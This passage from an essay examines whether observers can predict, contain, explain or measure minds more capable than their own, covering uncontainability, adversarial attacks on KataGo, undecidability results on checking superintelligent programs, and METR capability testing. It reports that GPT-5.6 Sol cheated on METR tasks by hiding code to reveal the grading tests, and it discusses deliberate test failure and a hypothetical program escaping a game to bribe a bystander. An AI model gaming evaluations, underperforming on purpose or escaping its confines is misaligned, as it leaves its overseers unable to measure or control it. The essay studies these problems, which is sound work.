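A thermostat is a harder case because it does adjust to its circumstances. Somebody who sets one to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of people present. The commenter who raises this example concludes that such predictions are not mysterious. The thermostat's actions vary so that the result can stay the same, and an observer who sees this pattern can infer that some kind of control system is at work even if she can't look inside it. This seems right, and it means that she can make such predictions without understanding the entity's mind. But a thermostat connected only to a heater will not keep a room at 20°C in a heatwave, so the observer also needs some idea of which obstacles the entity can overcome.

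Yampolskiy quotes two writers who are more confident about predicting a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that one would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggests that its builders could influence its values. An observer could then list the few values they would be likely to choose and expect the world to end up containing as much as possible of one of them. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions, since the laws of physics at least rule out some possibilities. Bostrom's list requires that the observer know who the builders are and that the builders succeed in giving the superintelligence the values they chose, and neither condition holds for a god or for Lem's ocean.

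### Strategies an observer could not recognise

The passenger may not know which road his friend will take, but he knows what a road is. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as uncontainable in some field, relative to an observer, if the observer can't hold all the agent's possible strategies in her mind and can't make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

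Noughts and crosses is the easy case, because a person who knows the basic strategy can always draw, however intelligent the opponent is. But Yudkowsky adds that this holds only while the opponent is confined to the board. He imagines a program that uses its own transistors as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. The story is far-fetched, but it shows that the limits a game places on an agent limit its overall capability only if it cannot act outside the game.

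An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can win with strategies that the observer would not recognise as winning even if she saw them beforehand. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century person who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. An air conditioner instead compresses a fluid, which makes it hot, lets it lose that heat outdoors, and then lets it expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. Even with an exact blueprint, he would have no reason to think this would work unless he knew how pressure affects temperature and how electricity could drive the compressor.

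Once the machine was running, though, he would feel the cold air within minutes. He could even have predicted the result if he had known that the people who brought the machine wanted a cool house and usually got what they wanted. Vingean prediction is therefore still possible with a strongly uncontainable agent, but it is risky to say what such an agent cannot do. The builder might have sworn that nobody could cool a house in a hot place with no river nearby, and he would have been wrong. He also could not have rejected a dangerous plan, because a sketch of a machine that filled the house with poison gas might have looked much the same to him.

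According to the sources that Yampolskiy quotes, people who expect strong uncontainability usually point to rich, partly understood fields such as human psychology, where earlier methods of manipulation often came as a surprise. They also argue that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. Skeptics point to fields that seem well understood. For instance, chemists know enough to be confident that no agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

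The historical argument is good evidence that unknown means exist, but not that people could never understand them. Tenth-century brains were much like ours, and a builder from that time could have learned how an air conditioner works if somebody had taught him the physics. He lacked knowledge, which is different from cognitive closure. Strong uncontainability can therefore arise without any difference in intelligence, and teaching could sometimes remove it.

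### When weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A strong player does not always win, even when everyone knows the rules and the goal. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by playing it against fixed copies of KataGo, and let it consult the copy's neural network while planning its moves. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, but it lost to human amateurs.

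The adversary, which does not play Go well, beats KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, a threat that human players can easily deal with. Searching more positions helped KataGo only somewhat, and the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

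The result also bears on Yampolskiy's proof, because the adversary could partly predict KataGo, a superhuman player, yet played worse than an amateur against anyone else. It made these predictions by consulting a copy of KataGo's network, and it used them to set traps rather than to copy KataGo's moves.

It also shows how badly a single measure of strength can fail. In the rating system that chess players use, a player rated d points below an opponent should on average score

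1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game. If KataGo were rated only 1,000 points above an amateur, the amateur should win about one game in 317. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it ought to do worse still, but it won 97 games in every 100. No rating can describe all three players correctly, because KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

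Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- They put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training against ever newer adversaries. It learned to beat all the earlier ones, but a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of its computing power, won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move.
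- They trained a program with a different type of neural network, and ring-shaped attacks beat that too.

The fixes had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary, reports that a new adversary beat a repaired version from December 2023 in 65% of games when that version searched 4,096 positions per move, but in only 27% when it searched 65,536. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to deal with an opponent that plays very differently.

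*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post, draws the conclusion in its title from these defeats. Whether that is right depends mostly on the meaning of "superhuman". KataGo plays far better than the best professionals in ordinary games, but it can't beat every human who has studied its weakness. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), some people had assumed that AI systems would stop falling for such tricks once they became capable enough.

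An entity's record predicts its results only against opponents like those it has already faced. KataGo had played a vast number of games, but apparently few or none against opponents who built these rings. The rule about surprising moves can also mislead an observer. If she trusted KataGo and saw it ignore a threatened group, she would conclude that she had missed something and raise her estimate of its position just before it lost.

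However, the adversary had advantages most opponents would lack. It trained against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their defeats, and it could consult their networks while it looked for a weakness. The human experts could study the adversary's games. An observer who faced KataGo without such preparation should still expect to lose. She should also expect to lose to an entity that is known to be skilled and wants to beat her, if nobody has a copy to practise against.

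## What mathematics proves about judging a more complex mind

People who had watched KataGo beat strong players did not expect a weak player to beat it. Proofs of what an entity's program can and cannot do might prevent such surprises, but mathematicians have shown that some of these proofs are impossible, even for an observer who has the program's complete text. This limit applies to any entity whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, agrees with Deutsch that this includes every physical being. A god outside physics might be an exception.

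### How complex a powerful predictor must be

The computer scientist Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked in 2006 how simple a very capable predictor could be. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can write out. A predictor, p, is a program that takes any finite string of bits and always answers with one bit, its guess at the next. It can learn the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if from some point on it never makes another mistake, so that for some number m,

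p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

Nobody has to know when that point has come, and the predictor may use unlimited time and memory. K is the complexity, again meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job.

For every predictor p, there is a sequence of bits ω that p gets wrong at every step. An opponent can construct ω one bit at a time by giving p the bits so far and writing down the opposite of its next guess. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then always repeats the last bit will be wrong about every bit of 101010…. A program that writes ω needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so ω is at most slightly more complex than p.

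Legg's theorem about complexity follows quickly. Suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn ω, so the complexity of ω must be greater than n. Therefore

n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, which gives K(p) > n − c,

where c is the fixed length of the extra instructions. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly this complexity is enough. It runs all programs of length up to n side by side and bases its predictions on one whose output matches the bits seen so far. Some of these programs will stall, so Legg builds in the number of programs that go on writing forever, which lets the predictor determine when to stop waiting for the rest. For n = 1,000, that number takes up about 1,021 bits. No program can calculate it for every n. If one could, a predictor could calculate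 the number instead of storing it, and would then be shorter than the theorem allows.

A simple mind can still sometimes predict a complex one. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in nothing but 0s, even if a billion random bits come first. And ω doesn't have to come from a superior mind. A person who could run a copy of a superintelligence's program could make all its predictions about her next choice wrong by doing the opposite.

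### The search for a proof

Legg's other theorem applies to an observer who has a predictor's program and wants to prove how capable it is. The observer works in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules in which a computer can check every proof. Legg shows that every consistent formal system that can express the claim "p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n" has a threshold m. When n is greater than m, the system contains no proof of the claim for any program p, although the claim is true of infinitely many programs.

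To see why, suppose that there were such a proof for some large n. A short program could then find one:

1. It goes through every possible text in the language of the system, shortest first, and checks whether the text is a valid proof.
2. It stops at the first valid proof that some program p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n.
3. It prints p.

Since this search program produces p, the complexity of p cannot be greater than the program's length. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the axioms and the checking, plus a few bits to write down n. In a standard coding, n = 1,000 takes about 18 bits and n = 1,000,000 about 30. For n = 1,000,000, the complexity of p would be at most about 30 bits more than the fixed part. But a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million must have a complexity of nearly a million. Unless the fixed parts are enormous,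 these bounds contradict each other, so the search can never succeed and the proof does not exist.

Legg estimates, without giving a calculation, that the threshold m would be on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of text, so the axioms and proof checker would have to be very compact for the threshold to be that low. If they were longer, the threshold would be higher, but the theorem would still hold above it.

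Very powerful predictors need very complex theories, which are hard to analyse mathematically, so Legg concludes that research on very general prediction must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem about proofs strengthens his case, because above the threshold the analysis is impossible even in theory. He also attributes the difficulty to sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute. If, for every large enough n, a program writes the first n bits of its sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, a single simple predictor can learn that sequence and all others like it. The predictor runs every program of length up to n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. An entity that kept acting at a steady pace, without outside influences, would produce a sequence of this kind. The theorems therefore do not rule out a simple method that eventually predicts every such entity, and Legg's construction provides one.

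But nobody could use this predictor. After seeing only 100 bits, it would need about 2²⁰² steps, or 6 × 10⁶⁰, to guess the next one. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would take about 10²⁵ times the age of the universe. Legg points out that his limit on predictors also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, since reversing a bit takes almost no time. A predictor fast enough to be useful will fail on some sequence that takes hardly longer to compute than the predictor's own guesses.

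### A checker for harmful programs

An observer may care more about whether an entity will hurt anyone than about how well it predicts. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether a program could determine this in advance. They treat a superintelligence as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. They then suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D will harm humans.

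They prove that no such checker can exist by showing that it would solve the halting problem. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it can affect nothing, and afterwards carries out some definite harmful act. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. In symbols,

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = "yes" exactly when T stops on I.

Anyone with the checker could therefore find out whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. For example, T could be a program that searches the even numbers from four up for one that is not the sum of two primes. A checker that correctly assessed the resulting HaltHarm would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

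Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could harm people. They conclude that no method can contain it, that is, stop it whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

A guard who blocks every program will never let a harmful one run, but he fails the last condition of this definition because he also blocks harmless ones. A less extreme guard could simulate each program for a year, allow it if it finished harmlessly, and block it otherwise. If his simulations were accurate, he would never allow a harmful program, although he would block many harmless ones that were slow. The theorem rules out sorting programs perfectly into harmful and harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate method might have an arbitrarily small error rate, and they don't show that any of its errors would have to involve allowing a harmful program.

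Accurate simulation would also be very hard, because the guard would need a definition of harm and would have to simulate everyone the entity might influence.

### Recognising superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They rely on Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

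The property of computing squares illustrates the proof. To find out whether T stops on I, one can write a program that takes a number, runs T on I, ignores the result and then squares the number. This program computes squares if T stops and never answers if T runs for ever. A procedure that could always tell whether a program computes squares would therefore solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any other property that a program which never answers lacks. If such a program has the property, the argument can start from the opposite property instead.

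Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as if it covered any property that some programs have and others lack. Having exactly forty lines is such a property, yet anyone can check it by counting. Fox therefore distinguishes semantic traits, which are the same for any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs, from syntactic traits, which can differ between such programs. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. Speed is a syntactic trait, because a programmer can slow a program down with useless loops without changing its answers.

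Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year over every reply, he argues, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the replies were. He is more confident that superintelligence depends on speed, because by definition it must beat people at everything, including very fast chess. He makes a similar point about containment. A machine might write down a secret while it works and erase it before answering. Anyone watching its memory could read the secret, even though its answers are the same as those of a machine that never wrote it down. If these traits are syntactic, Rice's theorem does not show that they are undecidable, and Fox concludes that the question remains open.

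Fox is right that the inference from Rice's theorem fails, but a time limit may not make superintelligence any easier to recognise. Suppose that an intelligent program must answer every question well, within a limit that grows generously with the length of the question. Take a fast program that does this, and change it so that before answering a question of k characters, it runs another program T on an input I for k steps. If T stops within those steps, the changed program prints nonsense. Otherwise it answers as before. If T never stops, the changed program is as good as the original. If T stops after a million steps, the changed program prints nonsense in reply to every question of a million characters or more. A procedure that could always tell whether the changed program answers every question well would therefore solve the halting problem. Fox accepts that some syntactic traits are undecidable.

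Limiting the questions makes more difference. If no question can be longer than 1,000 bits, and the program has an hour for each and starts afresh every time, then an observer who can recognise a good answer could in principle try them all. She would never finish, but only because there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ such questions. She could also, in principle, find out whether a given program will cause any harm in the next hundred years, if she had an exact model of the world to run it in.

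Fox's reply also doesn't refute the theorem about harm, since Alfonseca and colleagues proved it directly from the halting problem. He grants that containment is undecidable under their assumption that it depends only on a machine's outputs.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

Yampolskiy, who argued that people can't predict every decision a superintelligence makes, also argues that they couldn't understand all of its decisions afterwards. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He uses incomprehensibility to mean that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

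One of his arguments treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the decision process. To be useful, it must be shorter than the program but leave out nothing relevant. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He gives the example of a lender whose neural network considers a hundred facts about each applicant. He argues that an explanation mentioning only the two most important facts is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

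The counting is correct, but it does not show that any particular decision is one that nobody can shorten. An explanation also does not have to include everything that went into a decision. Suppose the lender's program adds up points and approves any applicant who scores zero or more. An unpaid debt and a lack of income cost one applicant 50 points, and the other 98 facts could have earned her at most 40. The explanation that these two facts were enough to get her rejected is short and exactly true. A real network combines its inputs in more complicated ways, so there may be no such simple explanation, depending on the network.

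Yampolskiy also makes a more ambitious argument, taken from his earlier work on possible minds. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, but there is no largest possible mind, so some possible minds have far more states than any human brain. He then applies the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two must share a hole. He concludes that people can never fully understand those minds.

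The argument works if fully understanding a mind means having a different state of one's own for each of its states. An observer with fewer states would have to represent at least two of the entity's states in the same way, and could not tell them apart. But people rarely understand things this way. A large enough warehouse of blank memory chips has more possible states than a brain, and nobody finds it mysterious. By this standard, a woman would need every one of her own states to fully understand her identical twin. The argument does show that an observer can't hold an exact working copy of a much larger mind in her head, but she could still know what that mind wanted or how well it played chess.

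Another argument uses a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Yampolskiy proposes matching an AI's decisions with statements about numbers, and explanations with proofs. Since some true statements have no proof, he infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching need not preserve the meaning of the decisions. This seems to defeat the argument, because the decisions could equally be numbered and matched with "1 = 1", "2 = 2" and so on, which all have proofs. For the argument to work, he would have to show that explaining a particular decision requires proving a particular unprovable statement.

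*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys impossibility claims and lists Rice's theorem and the theorem about harm as proven. It lists unexplainability and incomprehensibility, Yampolskiy's own claims, as not proven. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that both claims assume an explanation is a proof and leave it unclear how to measure accuracy. They count a narrower theorem by Arthur Charlesworth as proven. Charlesworth defined comprehending a program as producing correct proofs about it, and showed that on this strict definition no agent, human or artificial, can fully comprehend itself.

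The remaining part of Yampolskiy's case is mostly practical. An accurate explanation may be too long for anyone to read, and he notes that people hold only about seven items in short-term memory. He accepts that people are in theory as capable as any computer given unlimited time, so the difficulty is the same one that faced Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything.

### One program at a time

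Like Turing's halting theorem, these theorems concern checkers that must work for every program. For any single program and input, a correct checker exists. Either the program that always prints "harmful" or the one that always prints "harmless" gives the right answer, but the observer doesn't know which.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They argue that it can be possible to prove something about one program even if no procedure can decide it for all programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers have proved that a whole operating system does what its designers specified. The researchers add that AI developers could avoid building a system that runs arbitrary programs,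 and that a clever system would have little reason to run them.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that existing methods of proof work only for restricted kinds of program, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way because its input would be the state of the world. This argument raises a reasonable doubt about present methods but is not a mathematical proof.

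The busy beaver puzzle, which the paper uses to show how hard such questions are, now supports the other side. A busy beaver is a very simple imaginary computer that starts with a blank tape and writes as many marks before stopping as any machine with the same number of internal states can. The 2016 version of the paper reports that the best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, and that about forty others might never stop, though nobody had proved it. No general procedure can find the busy beaver for every number of states. But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines and proved that the record could not be beaten. The participants had to invent special arguments for the hardest machines, as the theorem suggests they would.

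People who build an entity can choose a design that makes such arguments easier, but others may not have that choice. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space. Fox worries that AI systems are becoming similarly opaque, since their developers train them without understanding how they work. But developers can look up the exact value of every parameter in a neural network and run it as often as they like, and people might be able to do neither with a machine from outer space.

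An observer can also test an entity when she can't prove anything about it. Suppose she shows a predictor the beginning of a sequence and it then gets the next 20 bits right. A predictor that was merely guessing would do this with probability

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

so by the odds formula, the result multiplies the odds that the predictor has learned the sequence, as against guessing, by about a million. She has good evidence of skill, and she does not need a proof or even the predictor's program. She still can't be certain that it will never make another mistake, which is part of what Legg's definition of learning requires. If she can question the entity as well, she may be able to use an interactive proof, in which a weak party checks a stronger party's claim through a series of challenges.

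Most of people's trust in computers already rests on this sort of experience. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody has proved that opening an application on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People open applications anyway, because billions of programs have run without anything like that happening. They add that the same confidence is not obviously justified with a superintelligence, which would be new and could adapt its behaviour.

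## Why tests show the least an entity can do but not the most

An observer who judges an entity by experience, as people judge the programs on their phones, infers its power from its effects. This usually gives a lower bound on what the entity can do, but an upper bound is much harder to get.

### Hume's pair of scales

The philosopher David Hume discussed this kind of reasoning in section XI of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). The main argument comes from a friend, speaking on behalf of the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who says that when we infer a cause from its effect, we may credit the cause only with what the effect requires. If a pair of scales lifts a ten-ounce body, the weight on the other side must exceed ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it exceeds a hundred. Similarly, nobody could tell from one picture by the Greek painter Zeuxis that he was also a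 sculptor.

The friend then applies the rule to the gods. If they made the universe, they have as much power, intelligence and benevolence as appears in it, and nobody can prove that they have more. He complains that philosophers infer a perfect god from an imperfect world, and then infer from that perfection that a better world must exist somewhere else.

Hume objects in his own voice that people often infer more than they have seen. Someone who finds a half-built house surrounded by bricks and mortar concludes that builders are at work and will finish it. Someone who finds one human footprint on a beach concludes that the sea has washed away a second. The friend answers that these conclusions depend on other experience of builders and feet. Considered alone, the print proves only that something of that shape made it. A god is one of a kind, and people know it only by its works, so they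 have no such experience of it.

By this reasoning, an observer can say more about an entity if she has met others like it. People who test a new AI system can compare it with earlier ones, but the scientists in Lem's *Solaris* knew of nothing similar to the ocean they were studying.

In a footnote, Hume goes further and calls it arbitrary to suppose that a cause known only by its effects will exert the same energy again. This seems too strict. An entity that has moved a planet might be unable to do it again, but assuming that it can't would also go beyond the evidence.

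The rule is also easy to misuse. The friend sometimes writes as if the gods have exactly as much power as they have shown, but the scales show only a minimum. If a ten-ounce body rises, the weight on the other side could be eleven ounces or eleven tons. He later concedes that a god may have attributes that nobody has seen it use, and calls this "mere possibility". That possibility may matter a great deal to an observer who has to decide whether to provoke the entity.

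Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, argued in a 1968 article, *The Argument from Design*, that the rule would end science. A scientist who said only that the cause of an effect has the power to produce it would have explained nothing. Physicists credited atoms with more properties than any single experiment required, then used those properties to predict the results of other experiments. This is a fair objection to using the rule to ban bold theories. But physicists could check their predictions about atoms, and a claim about an entity's unused power remains a conjecture until somebody checks it.

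### Ten levels of capability

Suppose an observer considers an entity equally likely to be at any of ten levels of capability. She can set a test at any level, and the entity can pass if its own level is at least that high. It passes a test at level 6, then tries one at level 8 and fails.

| | Levels 1 to 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% each | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
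| After the pass at level 6 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the failure at level 8 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pass doubles the probability of level 10, which gives her some reason to expect great power, but it also doubles the probability of level 6. A pass is equally likely at every level from 6 upwards, so by the odds formula, the odds between any two of those levels stay the same.

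Her opinion about the higher levels therefore depends on what she believed before the test. If she first thought each level was half as likely as the one below it, the pass would leave levels 6 to 10 in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. Level 6 would have a probability of 16/31, or 52%, and level 10 only 1/31, or 3%. An observer who began with equal odds would put level 10 at 20% after the same test.

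Only the failure gives her an upper bound, and only if the entity was trying to pass. An entity that failed deliberately could still be at level 8, 9 or 10. Even an entity that did its best may have misunderstood the instructions or lacked a tool it needed. According to Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), people who evaluate AI widely accept that their tests give only lower bounds. The usual explanation is that a different prompt or further training might have brought out an ability that the test missed.

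The example also assumes that capability is a single scale. That assumption is unsafe, because KataGo has lost games to a weak adversary. If an entity can fail at an easy task and succeed at a hard one, we can't infer much about its level from either result.

### Omnipotence and very great power

Theologians usually define omnipotence as the power to do anything that is logically possible, so being unable to draw a square circle doesn't count against a god's omnipotence. An entity that tried and failed to do something logically possible would not be omnipotent. But no list of successes could prove omnipotence, because a being with just enough power for those tasks would have succeeded too.

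Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, proposed in a 2002 column for *Scientific American* that any sufficiently advanced extraterrestrial intelligence would be indistinguishable from God. He argued that technology develops much faster than biology, and that any aliens people met would probably be far ahead of them. Humans learned to engineer genes within about half a century, so a civilisation a million years ahead might be able to make planets and stars, and conceivably even a universe. People who watched it do so could not tell it from a creator god by its power alone.

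In *The Existence of God* (1979), Swinburne argues that unlimited power is a simpler hypothesis than enormous but finite power, and is therefore preferable when the evidence fits both. He reasons that a particular finite limit would need its own explanation, while the absence of any limit would not. He claims that scientists likewise prefer the hypothesis that something travels infinitely fast to one that gives it some very large finite speed, when both fit the data equally well.

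How much this matters depends on how hard a test the observer can set. Let q be the probability she gives to unlimited power at the start, and let T be the chance that a being with limited power would pass the hardest test she can set and check. If the entity passes, her probability of unlimited power becomes

q / (q + (1 − q)T).

Suppose T is 1/10. A sceptic who started with q = 1/1,000 would end at about 1%, while a follower of Swinburne who started with q = 1/2 would end at 91%. If they could make the test harder without limit, T would shrink towards zero and even the sceptic would become nearly certain. But human observers will eventually run out of tests they can set and check, and after that, further successes can't bring their estimates any closer.

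The history of science gives Swinburne only mixed support. Many natural philosophers did think that light travels instantly, until the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer found evidence in 1676 that it takes time. The simpler hypothesis was reasonable but wrong. Like omnipotence, the hypothesis that an entity can do everything the laws of physics allow and nothing else contains no arbitrary number. Shermer's aliens would be roughly like this, and an observer who knew the laws would have an upper bound on what such an entity could do.

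### When METR ran out of hard tasks

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems against the time that people need for the same work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful ones take. They then run an AI model on the tasks and fit a curve to its results. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. One can write such a curve as

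chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person would need and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and says nothing about how long the model works on them, which is usually much less than a person would need.

The levels are less tidy than in the ten-level example. OpenAI's model GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

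To find h, the researchers need tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. By early 2026 they were running short of tasks that models failed. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

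The curve shows why the top of the range becomes so vague. Suppose that b = 1 and that a model solves all five of the longest tasks in a test, each of which would take a person 16 hours.

| Model's true horizon | Chance of solving one 16-hour task | Chance of solving all five |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 67% | 13% |
| 320 hours | 95% | 78% |
| 3,200 hours | 99.5% | 98% |

Five successes multiply the odds that the model has a 320-hour horizon rather than a 32-hour one by about six, but they multiply the odds of 3,200 hours rather than 320 by only about 1.2. So the observer would have learned almost nothing about whether the model could do two months of a person's work or more than a year and a half of it.

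OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. The evaluation that METR (2026) published in June found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. It exploited bugs, for example by hiding code in an early submission to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark the final one. METR got three estimates of its horizon, depending on how it treated these attempts:

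| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares testing the model to using a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when she puts on boots. METR considered none of the three figures for the model a robust measurement.

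Cheating is hard to score because it leaves open whether the model could have done the task properly. Counting it as failure may make the estimate too low, since the model might have been able to do the task, while a model that gets credit for cheating has shown only that it can find a bug. The third option, discarding the attempts where the model cheated, avoids assuming either way. But it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the top of the estimate's range is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

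METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The test could not provide an upper bound, but experience of similar models made a huge jump unlikely. Hume reasoned the same way about the missing footprint. Such an argument is only as good as the resemblance between the new model and the old ones, so nobody could use it for the first entity of its kind.

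A tester can also set harder tasks. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, with only five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's researchers then extended their main measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that can't be checked automatically for success.

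METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the models were trying, these failures give a rough upper bound on their judgement in such tasks. But the bound applies only to those models with the tools and instructions they had, so testers will have to look for a new one with every new model.

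### What an observer can grade

When no computer can mark the answers, the observer must mark them herself, so her own perception limits what she can find out. Mahran tries to make this limit precise in a preprint. He describes an examinee by which inputs it can tell apart, and assumes that it always gives the same reply to inputs it cannot tell apart.

He then proposes an "echo test". Suppose an observer has eight cards in different shades of grey, numbered from lightest to darkest, but can distinguish only four shades. Cards 1 and 2 look the same to her, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. She shows the examinee each card in turn, and it passes if it replies each time with a card that looks the same to her as the one she showed.

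An examinee that sees only "light" and "dark" must fail. It can't tell card 1 from card 3, so it gives the same reply to both, but no card looks to the observer like both of them. An examinee that sees the same four shades as the observer can pass, as can one that sees all eight. From a perfect score, she can conclude that the examinee sees at least four shades, but she can't tell whether it sees four, eight or eight thousand.

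Mahran proves that no other test the observer could grade by her own perception would give her more information about which inputs the examinee can tell apart. Testing the examinee harder won't help, because the missing information is about differences the observer can't see. A second observer would help only if he could tell apart a pair of cards that she can't, such as 1 and 2.

The result is limited because most skills require telling things apart, but that ability alone is not enough for them. A photocopier would pass the echo test without understanding anything. An observer can also see that an entity is better than she is, at least in a game like chess, where the rules determine who has won. She would have more trouble judging a philosophical argument, because she may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a bad one that sounds clever.

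Asking even an honest entity about its limits has a similar drawback. It can report the tasks it has failed, but Mahran points out that it can't discover from its own perception that two things it sees as identical are different. Looking inside an AI model can also miss differences. If an instrument that reads the model's internal state gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently, but if the readings are the same, the instrument may be too coarse to detect a difference.

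### Limits on computation

Physics offers another route to an upper bound, which doesn't depend on the entity failing anything. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the American physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could do. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one state into another that is completely distinguishable from it. A system with energy E can make at most

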